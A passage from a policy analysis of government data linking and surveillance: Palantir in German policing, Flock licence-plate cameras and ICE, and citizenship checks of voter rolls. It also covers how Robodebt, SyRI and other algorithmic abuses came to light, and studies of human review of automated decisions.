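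It is too early to say whether the courts can correct it. In March Woodcock could not grant relief without proof of a wider practice, and the government held most of that proof. The plaintiffs litigated for more than six months to get some of it. Observers elsewhere have had less success. An appeals court suspended an order that had barred agents in Minnesota from retaliating against peaceful protesters. In September 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit over the use of force against protesters and observers there (O'Neal, 2026, *ACLU ICE lawsuit over use of force during Operation Metro Surge dismissed*).

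Most of what the Maine plaintiffs describe required no advanced AI. Agents took photographs, made threats and typed notes. The software made a difference afterwards, when a record one agent created in Maine led officers to detain two women at the Canadian border.

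## Linking government and private databases

Border officers could act on the Maine agent's record because they could see it in their own systems. Linking databases in this way is often useful, but it also makes function creep easier, because officials can use data for a purpose nobody approved without collecting it again.

### Purpose limits and separate records

The legal principle of purpose limitation restricts function creep. Under European Union law, an organisation may collect personal data only for a specified purpose and may not then use it in ways incompatible with that purpose. American law is more piecemeal. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to disclose people's records without their consent, but it has many exceptions, including "routine uses" that each agency announces for itself. Under both systems, a legislature can authorise reuse for a new purpose.

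Keeping records separate limits the executive even if no agency abuses its own database. A tax office has records of who owes tax, and a roadside camera records which cars passed, but neither set of records alone shows who owes tax and parked near an opposition rally. If the files are linked, one official can list those people in minutes. The hypothetical police who checked a whole crowd for minor offences needed access to several agencies' records to do so.

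Keeping databases separate also forces an official who wants a file to ask another agency, which can refuse. In 1972 Richard Nixon's White House gave the head of the American tax service a list of political opponents to investigate, and he did not act on it. The White House would not have needed to ask him if it could have searched the tax returns itself. Congress tightened the confidentiality of tax returns in 1976.

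### The German ruling on police data analysis

In 2017 police in the German state of Hesse began using hessenDATA, a version of Palantir's Gotham software. It searches several police databases at once and shows the links between people, places and objects. An investigator can start with one name and find everyone, including victims and witnesses, linked to that person by an address, a phone number or an earlier case.

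On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Hesse's law on such analysis and a similar law in Hamburg were unconstitutional. The judges relied on a right the court had recognised in a 1983 census case, under which people may in principle decide how others use their personal data. They found that automated analysis interferes with this right because it reuses old data, possibly for a new purpose, and because it can produce knowledge about a person that no single file contained. Police therefore need a new justification for the analysis even if they collected every record lawfully. The German judges objected mainly to the breadth of the powers, whereas the Dutch ruling against SyRI had been based largely on secrecy.

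The court accepted that police sometimes have to find connections quickly to prevent serious crimes, and it did not ban the software. But it ruled that if a law lets police analyse almost any data by almost any method, they may do so only when there is a sufficiently specific danger to something as important as life, physical safety or liberty. A legislature can set a lower threshold if it restricts the data and methods. Hesse's law had allowed analysis before any specific danger existed, with few limits on data or methods. The court struck down Hamburg's law immediately. It gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to write a new one and imposed stricter conditions in the meantime.

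German police forces have continued to adopt Palantir's software. Bavaria began using it in 2024, and Baden-Württemberg signed a contract in 2025 before its parliament had passed a law allowing police to use it. Supporters say that without the software, investigators waste hours in an emergency searching incompatible systems one by one. Many critics object to depending on an American company for sensitive police work. The Society for Civil Rights (GFF), a legal group behind the 2023 case, challenged Bavaria's law in July 2025, partly because it allows analysis of data about people who are not suspected of a crime. That objection would also apply to German software, so replacing Palantir would not settle the constitutional question.

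### Flock's licence plate network

Flock Safety, an American company, sells cameras that read the number plates of passing cars. *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (Maass, 2026) explains that the system instantly compares each plate with "hotlists" of vehicles that police want to find. Common hotlists cover stolen cars and missing people, but one targets immigrants on behalf of ICE. The system also stores sightings, typically for 30 days, so officers can look up where a car has been. The network has well over 100,000 cameras, according to *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* (Wilkins, 2026).

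Flock's customers, which include police departments, businesses and homeowners' associations, own the data their cameras collect. A police department can open its data to other departments across the country. A city can therefore choose whether to share its data, but has little control over what outside officers do with it. Sania and colleagues add that private customers face weaker oversight than police do, and that informal sharing lets federal agencies get around state privacy laws.

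Flock says it has no contract with the Department of Homeland Security, although a University of Michigan guide (June 2026) says ICE had recently signed one with the company. Even without a contract, ICE can use the network by asking local officers to run searches on its behalf. The Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026) reports that the agency has cooperation agreements with police in more than 2,300 jurisdictions. In California, Colorado and Illinois, police logs showed more than 4,000 plate searches tagged with terms such as "immigration" or "ICE", according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s license plate app quietly expands a nationwide surveillance web*. Some of those searches took place in states that restrict such sharing.

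Officers must enter a reason for each search so that auditors can check it later. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told *The Atlantic* that officers' reasons had included "investigation", "hehehe" and "LOL". Suppose officers run 500 immigration searches, labelling 100 "immigration" and 400 "investigation". They also run 6,000 searches unrelated to immigration and label those "investigation" too. An auditor who looks for the word "immigration" will find only the first 100. To find the other 400, the auditor would have to check the case files for all 6,400 searches labelled "investigation". Blocking searches that mention immigration, as Flock has tried to do, can make audits less useful because it gives officers a reason to write something vaguer.

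Some officers have used the network for personal reasons. A police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, looked up his former girlfriend and her new boyfriend more than 200 times. Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026), a digest of surveillance news, reports that two officers recently resigned, one in St. Petersburg after an audit found he had tracked a woman and one in Sunnyside after being charged with stalking. The St. Petersburg case shows that audits can catch misuse, although checking one officer's repeated searches for one car is much easier than working out why thousands of officers wrote "investigation".

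The evidence most relevant to democracy came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights group that published Maass's article. In November 2025 it reported that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected to protests. Some of these searches may have concerned violence or vandalism, but when an officer gave only "protest" as the reason, an auditor could not tell whether the target was a suspect or had merely attended.

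Cities have begun to leave the network. Woodburn, Oregon, suspended its 24 cameras for 60 days in November 2025 as a precaution, without proof of abuse, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. A year later, the city council in Menomonie, Wisconsin, voted to cut Flock from its budget. Other cities have kept the cameras because they help police solve crimes. Leaving protects people only on a city's own streets, and its residents still drive past cameras elsewhere. This is one reason Sania and colleagues think a fragmented network can be harder to dismantle than a centralised one.

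ICE also has a phone app that scans a plate and retrieves the car's travel history and ownership records, so it does not depend on Flock. In November 2026, *ICE License Plate Readers* (Immigration Analytics, 2026) relayed *The Atlantic*'s finding that officers were scanning plates at random despite the department's privacy limits. Court records reviewed in *ICE is arresting immigrants on Long Island by surveilling parking lots* (Velásquez and Martinez, 2026) also describe agents watching car parks and running plates. As with Mobile Fortify, agents search first and then look for a reason to suspect someone.

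### Tax and health records

Immigrants without legal status often pay American taxes, and for decades the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) encouraged them to file by keeping their details confidential. In April 2025 the IRS agreed to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) find people's addresses. ICE asked about roughly 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied addresses for about 47,000.

Tax law allows some disclosures for criminal investigations, but the agency making the request must already have the taxpayer's address. This requirement keeps the IRS from becoming a general service for locating people. Michigan Public's *ICE has spun a massive surveillance web* (2026) reported that in February 2026 a federal judge found that the IRS had broken the law in the cases of more than 42,000 people. In a separate case that month, an appeals court declined to suspend the agreement.

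The health department gave ICE data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Medicaid also pays for emergency care for some immigrants without legal status. More than 20 states sued. A judge in California blocked the use of their residents' data, then ruled in December 2025 that the government could share basic details such as addresses and immigration status, but not medical records or data about citizens and permanent residents. The case over tax records ended differently, although ICE wanted much the same information, because Congress had protected tax records more strictly than Medicaid addresses.

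Neither transfer clearly burdens political activity, so neither meets the first condition for backsliding. The more immediate harm is that people may stop filing taxes or avoid hospitals. Court rulings give limited protection when ICE can find addresses elsewhere. Researchers at Georgetown University found that by 2022 the agency could locate three in four American adults through their utility records.

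### Drivers selected from financial data

In November 2025, *Feds monitoring, detaining drivers* (Tau and Burke, 2025) revealed that the US Border Patrol was using license plate cameras and an algorithm to flag drivers with "suspicious" travel patterns. Ten months later, 404 Media revealed that units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams choose drivers from financial records.

Cushing (2026) describes how one such case came to light. Officers in Montana stopped Kyle Olson, citing an obstructed number plate, and charged him with driving under the influence. During the court case, Olson's side received a document by a Border Patrol agent in Spokane, Washington. The agent wrote that restricted databases had suggested "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity".

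Cushing infers that the government is feeding bank records into an algorithm in bulk. The quoted document does not prove this, since the agent could have been reading the suspicious-transaction reports that banks must already file. Border Patrol defends the work as a sensible way to find criminals, and unusual payments can be a legitimate lead in a drugs investigation. The more serious problem is that the official reason for the stop hid the real one. Drivers who believe police stopped them over a dirty number plate have no reason to challenge the use of their financial records, and drivers whom police search and let go may never get to court.

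### Matching voter rolls with immigration records

A mistake in a voter roll can prevent a citizen from voting, whereas errors in most linked databases affect politics only indirectly. The main American tool for checking voters' citizenship is SAVE, which Congress created in 1986 to check non-citizens' eligibility for benefits. The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describes how the government changed SAVE in 2025. Before then, it mostly searched for one person at a time in immigration files, so it could not ordinarily confirm the citizenship of someone born in the United States. It is now linked to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and accepts whole voter rolls at once.

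The Social Security Administration has said that its data are not reliable for checking citizenship, according to the Fair Elections Center. Someone may get a Social Security number as an immigrant, become a citizen ten years later and register to vote, while the agency's record still lists them as a non-citizen. Naturalised citizens therefore face most of the risk of being wrongly flagged as non-citizens.

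NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) gives the government's national totals. The Texas Tribune found errors in 29 Texas counties. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, conducted the widest study of accuracy, which examined four jurisdictions. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) reports the study's main result.

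| Where | Voters checked | Flagged as possible non-citizens | Citizens among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 states | 65 million | 28,635 | No full count |
| Texas | More than 18 million | 2,724 | At least 87 |
| Duval County, Texas | Not reported | 3 | 3 |
| Four jurisdictions | Not reported | Not reported | 22% |

If the 22% rate held nationally, about 6,300 of the 28,635 people flagged would be citizens. Such errors would affect only about one in every 10,000 voters checked, but they would make up a large share of the flags because few non-citizens are registered. The four jurisdictions may not be typical, and even local counts conflict. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Travis County, Texas, told the federal government the state had already verified the citizenship of 65 of the 97 people flagged there, but The Fulcrum reported that only eight had proof on file at the state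 agency.

Nissenbaum (2026) reports in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* that the think tank found SAVE performs poorly as the only test of citizenship but is valuable as an initial screen. Its effect therefore depends largely on what officials do when it flags a voter. Texas told counties to demand proof of citizenship from flagged voters and remove those who did not reply. As with Robodebt, people had to prove the computer wrong, and a citizen who missed the letter could lose their registration.

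The Justice Department built a national programme around these checks. It demanded complete voter rolls from 49 states and Washington, D.C., including driving licence and Social Security numbers, and sued states that refused. At least 18 states complied. The department passed their data to Homeland Security, which ran it through SAVE, and arranged to share voter files with ICE's investigative arm. Participating states agreed to remove, within 45 days, voters whom the department flagged as ineligible. This account comes from *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ’s nationwide voter roll crusade* (Rivas, 2026), published by Democracy Docket, a news site founded by a Democratic election lawyer.

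Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down the programme on 9 October 2026, in a case brought by the campaign group Common Cause. She found that no law authorised it, that the department had not properly considered the risk of flagging citizens, and that the policy had already removed citizens from the rolls. The department had relied partly on the Civil Rights Act of 1960, which requires a demand for voting records to state its basis and purpose, a form of purpose limitation. She found that the department had not complied with this requirement.

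The government appealed a week later. On 2 November, the day before the midterm elections, Judge Sooknanan refused to suspend her ruling during the appeal (*Common Cause v. U.S. Department of Justice*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). The department had argued that its letters were only requests, but she pointed out that they used the word "demanding".

Her ruling did not stop states from using SAVE themselves. She had blocked the expanded system in a separate case in June, but the Supreme Court let it resume on 25 September while the appeal in that case continued. The majority said her June order prevented checks on individual voters that are lawful even shortly before an election. The three dissenting justices objected that the majority had ignored the risk to recently naturalised citizens.

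The voter-roll programme meets the first condition for backsliding more directly than Robodebt did, because wrongly removing citizens from the rolls burdens voting itself, whether or not anyone intended it. There is no evidence that the programme changed a result or that its errors favoured one party. Keeping non-citizens off the rolls is also a legitimate aim, and some of the people flagged in Texas had been registered by mistake. Whether the programme meets the second condition is less clear. A court stopped it nationally, but less than four weeks before an election, and whether it persists now depends largely on the appeals.

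### Keeping the benefits of linked data

Keeping records separate can also lead to deaths. The National Socialist Underground, a neo-Nazi group, murdered ten people in Germany between 2000 and 2007, and police and intelligence agencies in different states failed to connect the crimes until 2011. License plate cameras can find a kidnapper's car in time to help the victim. Comparing benefit claims with death records can stop payments to people who have died. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance* (2025) argues that well-designed checks of voter rolls can support both access to voting and the integrity of elections.

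Many of these benefits do not require a permanent, searchable record of everyone. A camera can compare each plate with a list of stolen cars and missing people and then delete the rest. New Hampshire requires police to delete plates within three minutes unless they match. This prevents detectives from later checking which cars were near a murder, so other states may reasonably want to keep data for longer. Agencies can also exchange answers instead of files. A benefits office can ask the tax office whether an applicant's stated income is correct and receive a yes or no, without the person's employer and address.

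Police should be allowed to run the most intrusive searches of stored records only for specific and serious dangers, as the German court requires. Requiring officers to enter a case number instead of a typed reason would add little work and would let an auditor compare a random sample of searches with the case files. In an emergency, officers could search first and justify it the next day. Someone outside the agency should check the searches, since a department that wants the data has little reason to look hard for misuse.

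Agencies should also treat a match as the start of an inquiry, and should have to prove their case before they take away money or a vote. Election officials could check newer naturalisation records and the state's own documents before writing to anyone, and keep a voter registered until they had evidence of ineligibility. This would take more staff time for each flag, but Texas had only 2,724 flags among 18 million voters.

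## Which institutions found the abuses, and how long it took

Safeguards like these do little unless someone notices when an agency ignores them, makes it public and gets it stopped. Usually, different people did each of these. Government lawyers in Australia detected the flaw in Robodebt in 2014, before the scheme began. Journalists disclosed the false debts about two years later, and it took a Federal Court case in 2019 to correct the scheme. In the Dutch childcare scandal, an employee who handled parents' objections between 2014 and 2016 warned a supervisor. The ombudsman and the press later informed the public, and the Council of State's 2019 ruling removed the legal basis for automatically requiring parents to repay the full amount. Amsterdam is the main exception, because the city tested Smart Check, reported the poor results and ended the pilot itself.

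### Ten cases compared

The table covers ten cases that have ended. The last column is the final year minus the starting year, so each figure may be off by up to a year. A dash means the date of the first warning is unclear.

| Case | Start | First warning | First public exposure of the problem | What ended it | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US foreign students' records | 2025 | — | Students and their lawyers, 2025 | More than 100 lawsuits, 2025 | 0 |
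| Amsterdam's Smart Check | 2023 | Participation Council, 2022 | The city's own pilot, 2023 | The city, 2023 | 0 |
| Michigan's MiDAS | 2013 | — | Claimants, 2015 | The state agency, facing lawsuits, 2015 | 2 |
| ICE detention scores, New York | 2017 | — | Civil liberties lawyers, 2020 | Court order, 2020 | 3 |
| Robodebt | 2015 | Government lawyers, 2014 | Press, by early 2017 | Government concession during a court case, 2019 | 4 |
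| British visa sorting | 2015 | — | Campaigners, by 2020 | The Home Office, before a court hearing, 2020 | 5 |
| Chicago's list | 2013 | — | Published evaluation, 2016 | Police, 2019 | 6 |
| Dutch childcare risk model | 2013 | An employee, by 2016 | Ombudsman, 2017 | The tax authority, during the scandal, 2019 | 6 |
| SyRI | 2014 | — | Campaigners' lawsuit, 2018 | Court ruling, 2020 | 6 |
| Pasco County's offender list | 2011 | — | *Tampa Bay Times*, 2020 | Settlement of a lawsuit, 2024 | 13 |

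The median delay from start to end is four and a half years. Adding Rotterdam's welfare model, which the city used from 2017 to 2021, would lower it to four years, and leaving out the two cases that ended within a year would raise it to five and a half. Dating the Dutch case from the first wrongful accusations in 2005 would not change it.

Most of the delay came before the abuses were exposed. The median time from the start of a practice to its exposure was three years, and the median time from exposure to its end was one year. This split is rough because in several cases the first clear exposure was the lawsuit that also ended the practice.

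Lawsuits helped end seven of the ten practices that were stopped. In five of those seven cases, the authorities settled, conceded or dropped the practice before a final judgment. That helped the people affected, but often left no ruling to stop another agency from doing the same.

### Abuses that nobody found

A table like this can include only abuses that came to light, so it cannot show how many stayed hidden, and it probably makes the delays look shorter than they are. Suppose 100 abusive systems start in the same year, and each year people discover a tenth of those still hidden. After ten years they have found about 65, half of them by the fourth year. A researcher who studied only those 65 would report a median delay of four years, although it takes seven years to find half of all 100. Leaving out cases that are still running has a similar effect. If the table included three such cases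 and each lasted at least six years, its median would rise to six.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because long and harmful scandals attract inquiries, while a fault that an official fixes within a month rarely makes the news. Some abuses are also easier to discover than others. People charged with a false debt get a letter about it, but police do not usually tell protesters that they have searched for their faces. Sania and colleagues acknowledge similar gaps in their comparison, because they relied on public information about secretive systems.

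Comparing two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many abuses remain hidden. Suppose journalists find 20 abuses in a country's agencies and auditors find 15, with 5 appearing on both lists. The journalists found a third of the auditors' cases, so they may have found about a third of all abuses, which would put the total at about 60. The two groups together found 30, so about 30 would remain hidden. In practice, auditors learn of some cases from newspapers, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

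### Journalists, claimants and their lawyers

Journalists were most useful when people knew what was happening to them but not why. Families in Pasco County knew that deputies kept coming to the door, and reporters established that the visits were based on a list and how many the deputies had made. Press coverage achieved less against Robodebt. The government defended the scheme after press reports in early 2017 and kept it going for almost three more years.

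Claimants and their lawyers acted fastest when people quickly learned of a decision against them. Foreign students could see that they had lost the records they needed to study in the United States, and they got a result within weeks. People received no such notice of SyRI's risk reports, and the case against the system succeeded only because organisations were able to sue.

### Tribunals and courts

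Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, concluded that Robodebt was unlawful more than two years before the government did. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, issued the first of five decisions explaining why. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* records a later government's account of what followed, which cites at least 424 tribunal cases on the use of averaging.

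The department responsible for the scheme neither appealed nor changed its method. Appeals would have moved the cases to a higher level of the tribunal, where decisions became public. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission found that not appealing had shielded the government from bad publicity, and that officials "felt free to reject the reasoning" in Carney's decisions. Australian Government figures show 681,292 reviews under the version of the scheme that began in early 2017.

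Some officials did not know what the tribunal had decided. A manager in charge of appeals told the Royal Commission that she had not read a key 2017 ruling. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports her explanation that a branch of 40 could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is a heavy load of 325 decisions per person, but the branch could have noticed a ruling that a scheme affecting hundreds of thousands of people was unlawful without reading every decision. Several of the Commission's recommendations aim to stop officials from ignoring such rulings.

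Carney testified that he lost his tribunal post after ruling against the government five times (The New Daily, 2024). This could make other tribunal members more cautious, although the order of events does not prove that the rulings were the reason.

The Hague District Court's single judgment on SyRI had more effect than Carney's decisions, which settled only the debts in front of him, because the court ruled on the law behind the system. Even a broad court order may not last. In EPIC's *CyberScoop* (2026), an American privacy group celebrated the June ruling against the linked SAVE database as a victory for voting rights, but three months later the Supreme Court let the government resume using the system.

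### Ombudsmen, auditors and data protection authorities

An ombudsman can investigate without waiting for anyone to sue, but usually has no power to order a remedy. In August 2017, a year before the press made the scandal widely known, the Dutch ombudsman reported on 232 parents from the Eindhoven case and recommended compensation. The tax authority did not change its approach to repayment for another two years.

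Australia's ombudsman reported on Robodebt in April 2017, a month after Carney's first decision. The report criticised how the department treated people but did not find the scheme unlawful, partly because officials had misled the ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission examined at length how they did so. The government later cited the report to defend the scheme. An investigation that relies on an agency for its facts can end up protecting that agency. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also counted the Information Commissioner, who oversees privacy, among the checks that did not or could not stop the scheme.

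Auditors can often demand an agency's files, so they can see patterns that no single claimant can. Michigan's state auditor could establish that the agency generally failed to notify people properly, while one person could say only that their own fraud notice never arrived. The auditor's finding did not by itself get anyone's money back.

In Austria, the data protection authority's ruling on one protester's case cast doubt on every similar facial recognition search since 2020. The Dutch data protection authority acted too late to protect the parents in the childcare benefits scandal. It imposed its fines in 2021 and 2022, after the tax authority had stopped using the risk model and the cabinet had resigned. Fining a ministry also has limited effect, because it mostly moves money between public budgets.

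### Parliaments and elections

The Dutch parliament noticed part of the childcare problem before the risk model existed. In November 2010 the lower house passed a motion asking the government to recover money from fraudulent childminding agencies instead of from parents who had acted in good faith. The social affairs minister replied that this was not legally possible and that parents should sue the agencies. Parliament could have changed the law, but it went on to demand stricter fraud prevention. Ten years after the motion, a parliamentary committee gave a thorough account of the injustice, and the cabinet resigned.

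Voters can remove a government, but they choose between parties on many issues at once. Australia's governing coalition won the May 2019 election although the press had been reporting false debts for more than two years. The next election, in 2022, led to the Royal Commission, which disclosed far more than the court case had, but by then the scheme had been over for more than two years. In Hungary, the case against the Pride organisers ended after the 2026 election, but the facial recognition law remained.

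### Spain's ruling on source code

Spain's government uses a program called BOSCO to decide who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Everyone who already had the discount had to reapply under stricter rules by the end of 2018. *The social value of the freedom to study source code in* (2026), from FSFE, a group that campaigns for free software, reports that about 1.5 million people succeeded, compared with 2.4 million previous recipients and an estimated 4.5 million people who met the criteria. Many eligible people may never have applied, so these figures do not show that BOSCO made mistakes, but some refusals looked wrong. For example, the program rejected a retired widow because she had applied under the income test, even though she qualified regardless of her income.

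Civio, a Madrid non-profit that investigates public bodies, first requested BOSCO's source code in 2018. In 2019 Spain's transparency council granted access to the technical documents and test results but withheld the code as intellectual property. According to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* (2025), the group revealed significant errors in BOSCO that year. Two courts then ruled that the government could keep the code secret.

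Spain's Supreme Court overruled them on 11 September 2025 (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025). The judges reasoned that when software makes a decision automatically, the grounds for it lie in how the software is built, so people may need to see the code to check whether it follows the law. They also noted that Spain had no independent authority to check that such programs worked properly. An error in BOSCO could affect thousands of people, unlike a mistake by one official.

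The government had argued that disclosure would harm its intellectual property and public security. The judges found the first argument weak because the state had written BOSCO for a public purpose and was not trying to sell it. They accepted that publishing code can make a program's weaknesses more dangerous, but pointed out that this is true of all software. If that risk were enough to justify secrecy, the government could refuse every request. Outside experts might also find weaknesses in time for them to be fixed. The court suggested reducing the remaining risks with conditions, such as a promise to keep the code confidential.

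The ruling does not forbid automated decisions or find that BOSCO wrongly refused anyone. It applies only in Spain, and FSFE notes that a Dutch citizen lost a similar case over the code of an app for watching parliamentary debates. Compliance has been slow. Civio still did not have BOSCO's code at the end of 2025, and it had counted 1,266 cases over about a decade in which Spanish public bodies ignored transparency rulings. Vink (2026) reported in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that by August 2026 Civio was preparing new requests and looking for two or three cases to take to court.

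Reading the code is most useful when a program follows fixed rules, because an expert can compare each rule with the law. It is less useful for a machine-learning model, because someone would also have to test the model on real cases to learn whether it wrongly flagged one group more than another. Amsterdam ran this kind of test on Smart Check.

### What algorithm registers reveal

An algorithm register is a public list of the software that agencies use. A good one would show which systems exist, what they are for and what data they use, so journalists and campaigners wouldn't have to spend years requesting this information. But agencies usually write their own entries, and these can be flattering, as Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check is.

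Registers were not the first to expose the problem in any of the ten cases in the table, partly because many of the systems were older than the registers. Civio wants Spain to have a compulsory national register. Its own inquiries revealed that in October 2024 Spanish police had stopped using Veripol, software meant to detect false crime reports, because its results had no legal validity. Registers would be more useful if they included test results and error rates, and if someone outside the agency checked them.

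### Cuts to American oversight bodies

An executive can weaken its internal watchdogs more easily than it can weaken courts or newspapers. On 21 March 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security told nearly all the staff of three oversight offices that it was abolishing their jobs, according to *Denouncing into the void*, a report by the human rights group WOLA. One office dealt with civil rights and civil liberties, another with immigration detention, and the third with problems in immigration applications. CBS News' *DHS gutting offices that offer civil rights and immigration liaison services* quotes the department's complaint that the offices often acted as "internal adversaries that slow down operations". An office can hardly check whether an operation respects people's rights without causing some delay.

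Human rights groups sued, and the department said it would keep the offices open with far fewer staff. A judge declined to halt the cuts in May 2025. Two months later, Bloomberg Government's *Homeland Axing of Oversight Complied With Funding Law, GAO Says* (2025) reported that Congress's audit office had found no breach of the law on withholding approved funds. That finding did not settle whether the offices could still do their work.

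Court records from early 2026 suggest that they mostly could not. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* gives these figures:

| Measure | Before the cuts | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights office staff | 147 | About 40 |
| Detention ombudsman's staff | 118 | 5 |
| Share of civil rights complaints directly investigated | 20% | 3% |

The department also began to require that complaints be made in English, through a website. Federal News Network's *Countdown until partial shutdown* (2026) reports that a record 73,000 people were in immigration detention. The detention ombudsman had one employee for every 14,600 of them. In May 2026 the department reportedly closed the ombudsman's office, blaming a lack of funds, although the law establishing it remained in force. These cuts make it harder to detect misuse of software such as Mobile Fortify, because people whom agents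 wrongly scan or detain have fewer places to complain without hiring a lawyer.

On 24 January 2025, President Donald Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports that the dismissals covered every cabinet department except Justice and Homeland Security. Those dismissed received two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice of such dismissals and specific reasons for them.

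Eight of them sued. The judge found that Trump had almost certainly broken the law but refused to reinstate them, because Trump could dismiss them again after giving proper notice. Meanwhile, Trump nominated replacements at several departments. The judge postponed a decision on other remedies until the Supreme Court ruled in a related case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The lawsuit was still open in July 2026.

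These changes are closer to executive aggrandisement than most of the cases in the table. A new government may reorganise departments and choose many of its own officials, but here an elected executive weakened bodies whose job was to investigate it. The changes did not involve AI, though they affect how likely anyone is to discover its misuse.

### Postponed duties in Europe

The European Union has delayed new checks on AI rather than cutting existing ones. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as managing risks, keeping logs and allowing human oversight, were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most uses in policing, welfare and migration, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

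Supporters of the delay argued that companies needed technical standards that were not yet ready, a reasonable concern because vague duties are hard to follow or enforce. The Act's existing bans still apply, but agencies can use high-risk systems for 16 more months without meeting the delayed duties. If exposure takes about three years, as it did in the median case, the public may not learn of an abuse that begins in that period until 2029 or 2030.

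## Human officials as a check on automated decisions

Human oversight is one of the duties that the European Union postponed, and governments already cite it to defend their software. When an assessment found bias in Britain's fraud model, the welfare department replied that a human always made the final decision. Officials can restrain an automated system as reviewers or as insiders. A reviewer examines one output, such as an alert or a fraud flag, and decides whether to act on it, which can spare one person from a mistake. An insider objects to the system itself by refusing to run it, warning superiors or telling someone outside. This might stop the practice for everyone, but it usually carries more personal risk than reviewing.

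### How reviewers go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output despite signs that it is wrong. Selective adherence means following the system's advice when it fits one's prejudices and overruling it when it does not. Suppose software wrongly flags 100 people in each of two ethnic groups, and reviewers clear 80 of those in the group they trust but 40 of those in the group they distrust. The distrusted group then faces 60 needless investigations and the trusted group 20. Auditing the software alone would not reveal this disparity, because it wrongly flagged the same number of people in each group.

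*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three Dutch experiments that tested for both biases. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that conflicted with it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, however, they showed selective adherence, following the advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about ethnic minorities, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

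The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither bias. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, publicity can improve human review, though perhaps not for long. The officials may also have been more careful in the study than they would be at work. The experiments compared an algorithm with an expert, so people could have trusted both too much without the researchers detecting it.

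Newer work is less reassuring about discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's research centre, reports an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made simulated hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were about as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. Most reviewers see one case at a time, which makes a pattern of discrimination hard to notice.

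*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2025) describes a trial involving real bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. In cases chosen at random, a judge received an algorithm's risk score and recommendation before deciding whether a defendant should pay cash bail. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The researchers also estimated that the algorithm would have done worse than the judge if it had decided alone.

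In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the American technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require such oversight. He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, and that the policies create "a false sense of security" and let agencies adopt flawed software while avoiding blame for the harm. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that its reviewers can catch errors, before the public approves the system.

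Green is right to put the burden of proof on the agency. Reviewers cannot fix a system whose basic method is wrong. For example, officials checking debts that Robodebt had calculated by averaging used averaging again. But imperfect review may be much better than none, and the best field evidence from policing supports both points.

### Checking facial recognition alerts in London

When the Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019, British data protection law barred police from making significant decisions about people solely by automated means, unless another law allowed it. So officers had to judge each alert before anyone stopped the person flagged. University of Essex researchers watched the last six trials from the control rooms and on the street, and Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019) gives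 the results.

The system produced 42 alerts that the researchers could analyse. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, four of whom disappeared into the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that officers had accepted a wrong match in 14 cases, or almost two-thirds.

Even if all 16 rejected alerts were wrong, officers caught at most about half of the wrong alerts, which numbered at least 30. Review still roughly doubled the chance that police stopped the right person, since only 19% of the alerts proved correct, compared with 36% of the completed stops.

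Officers appear to have become more sceptical with practice, based on the figures in Fussey, Davies and Innes's *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*. The table groups these figures by place. Its totals are slightly higher than those above because one person set off two alerts in Romford.

| Trials | Alerts | Accepted by officers | Confirmed correct |
|---|---|---|---|
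| Stratford, June and July 2018 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Soho, December 2018 | 14 | 6 | 2 |
| Romford, January and February 2019 | 24 | 16 | 7 |

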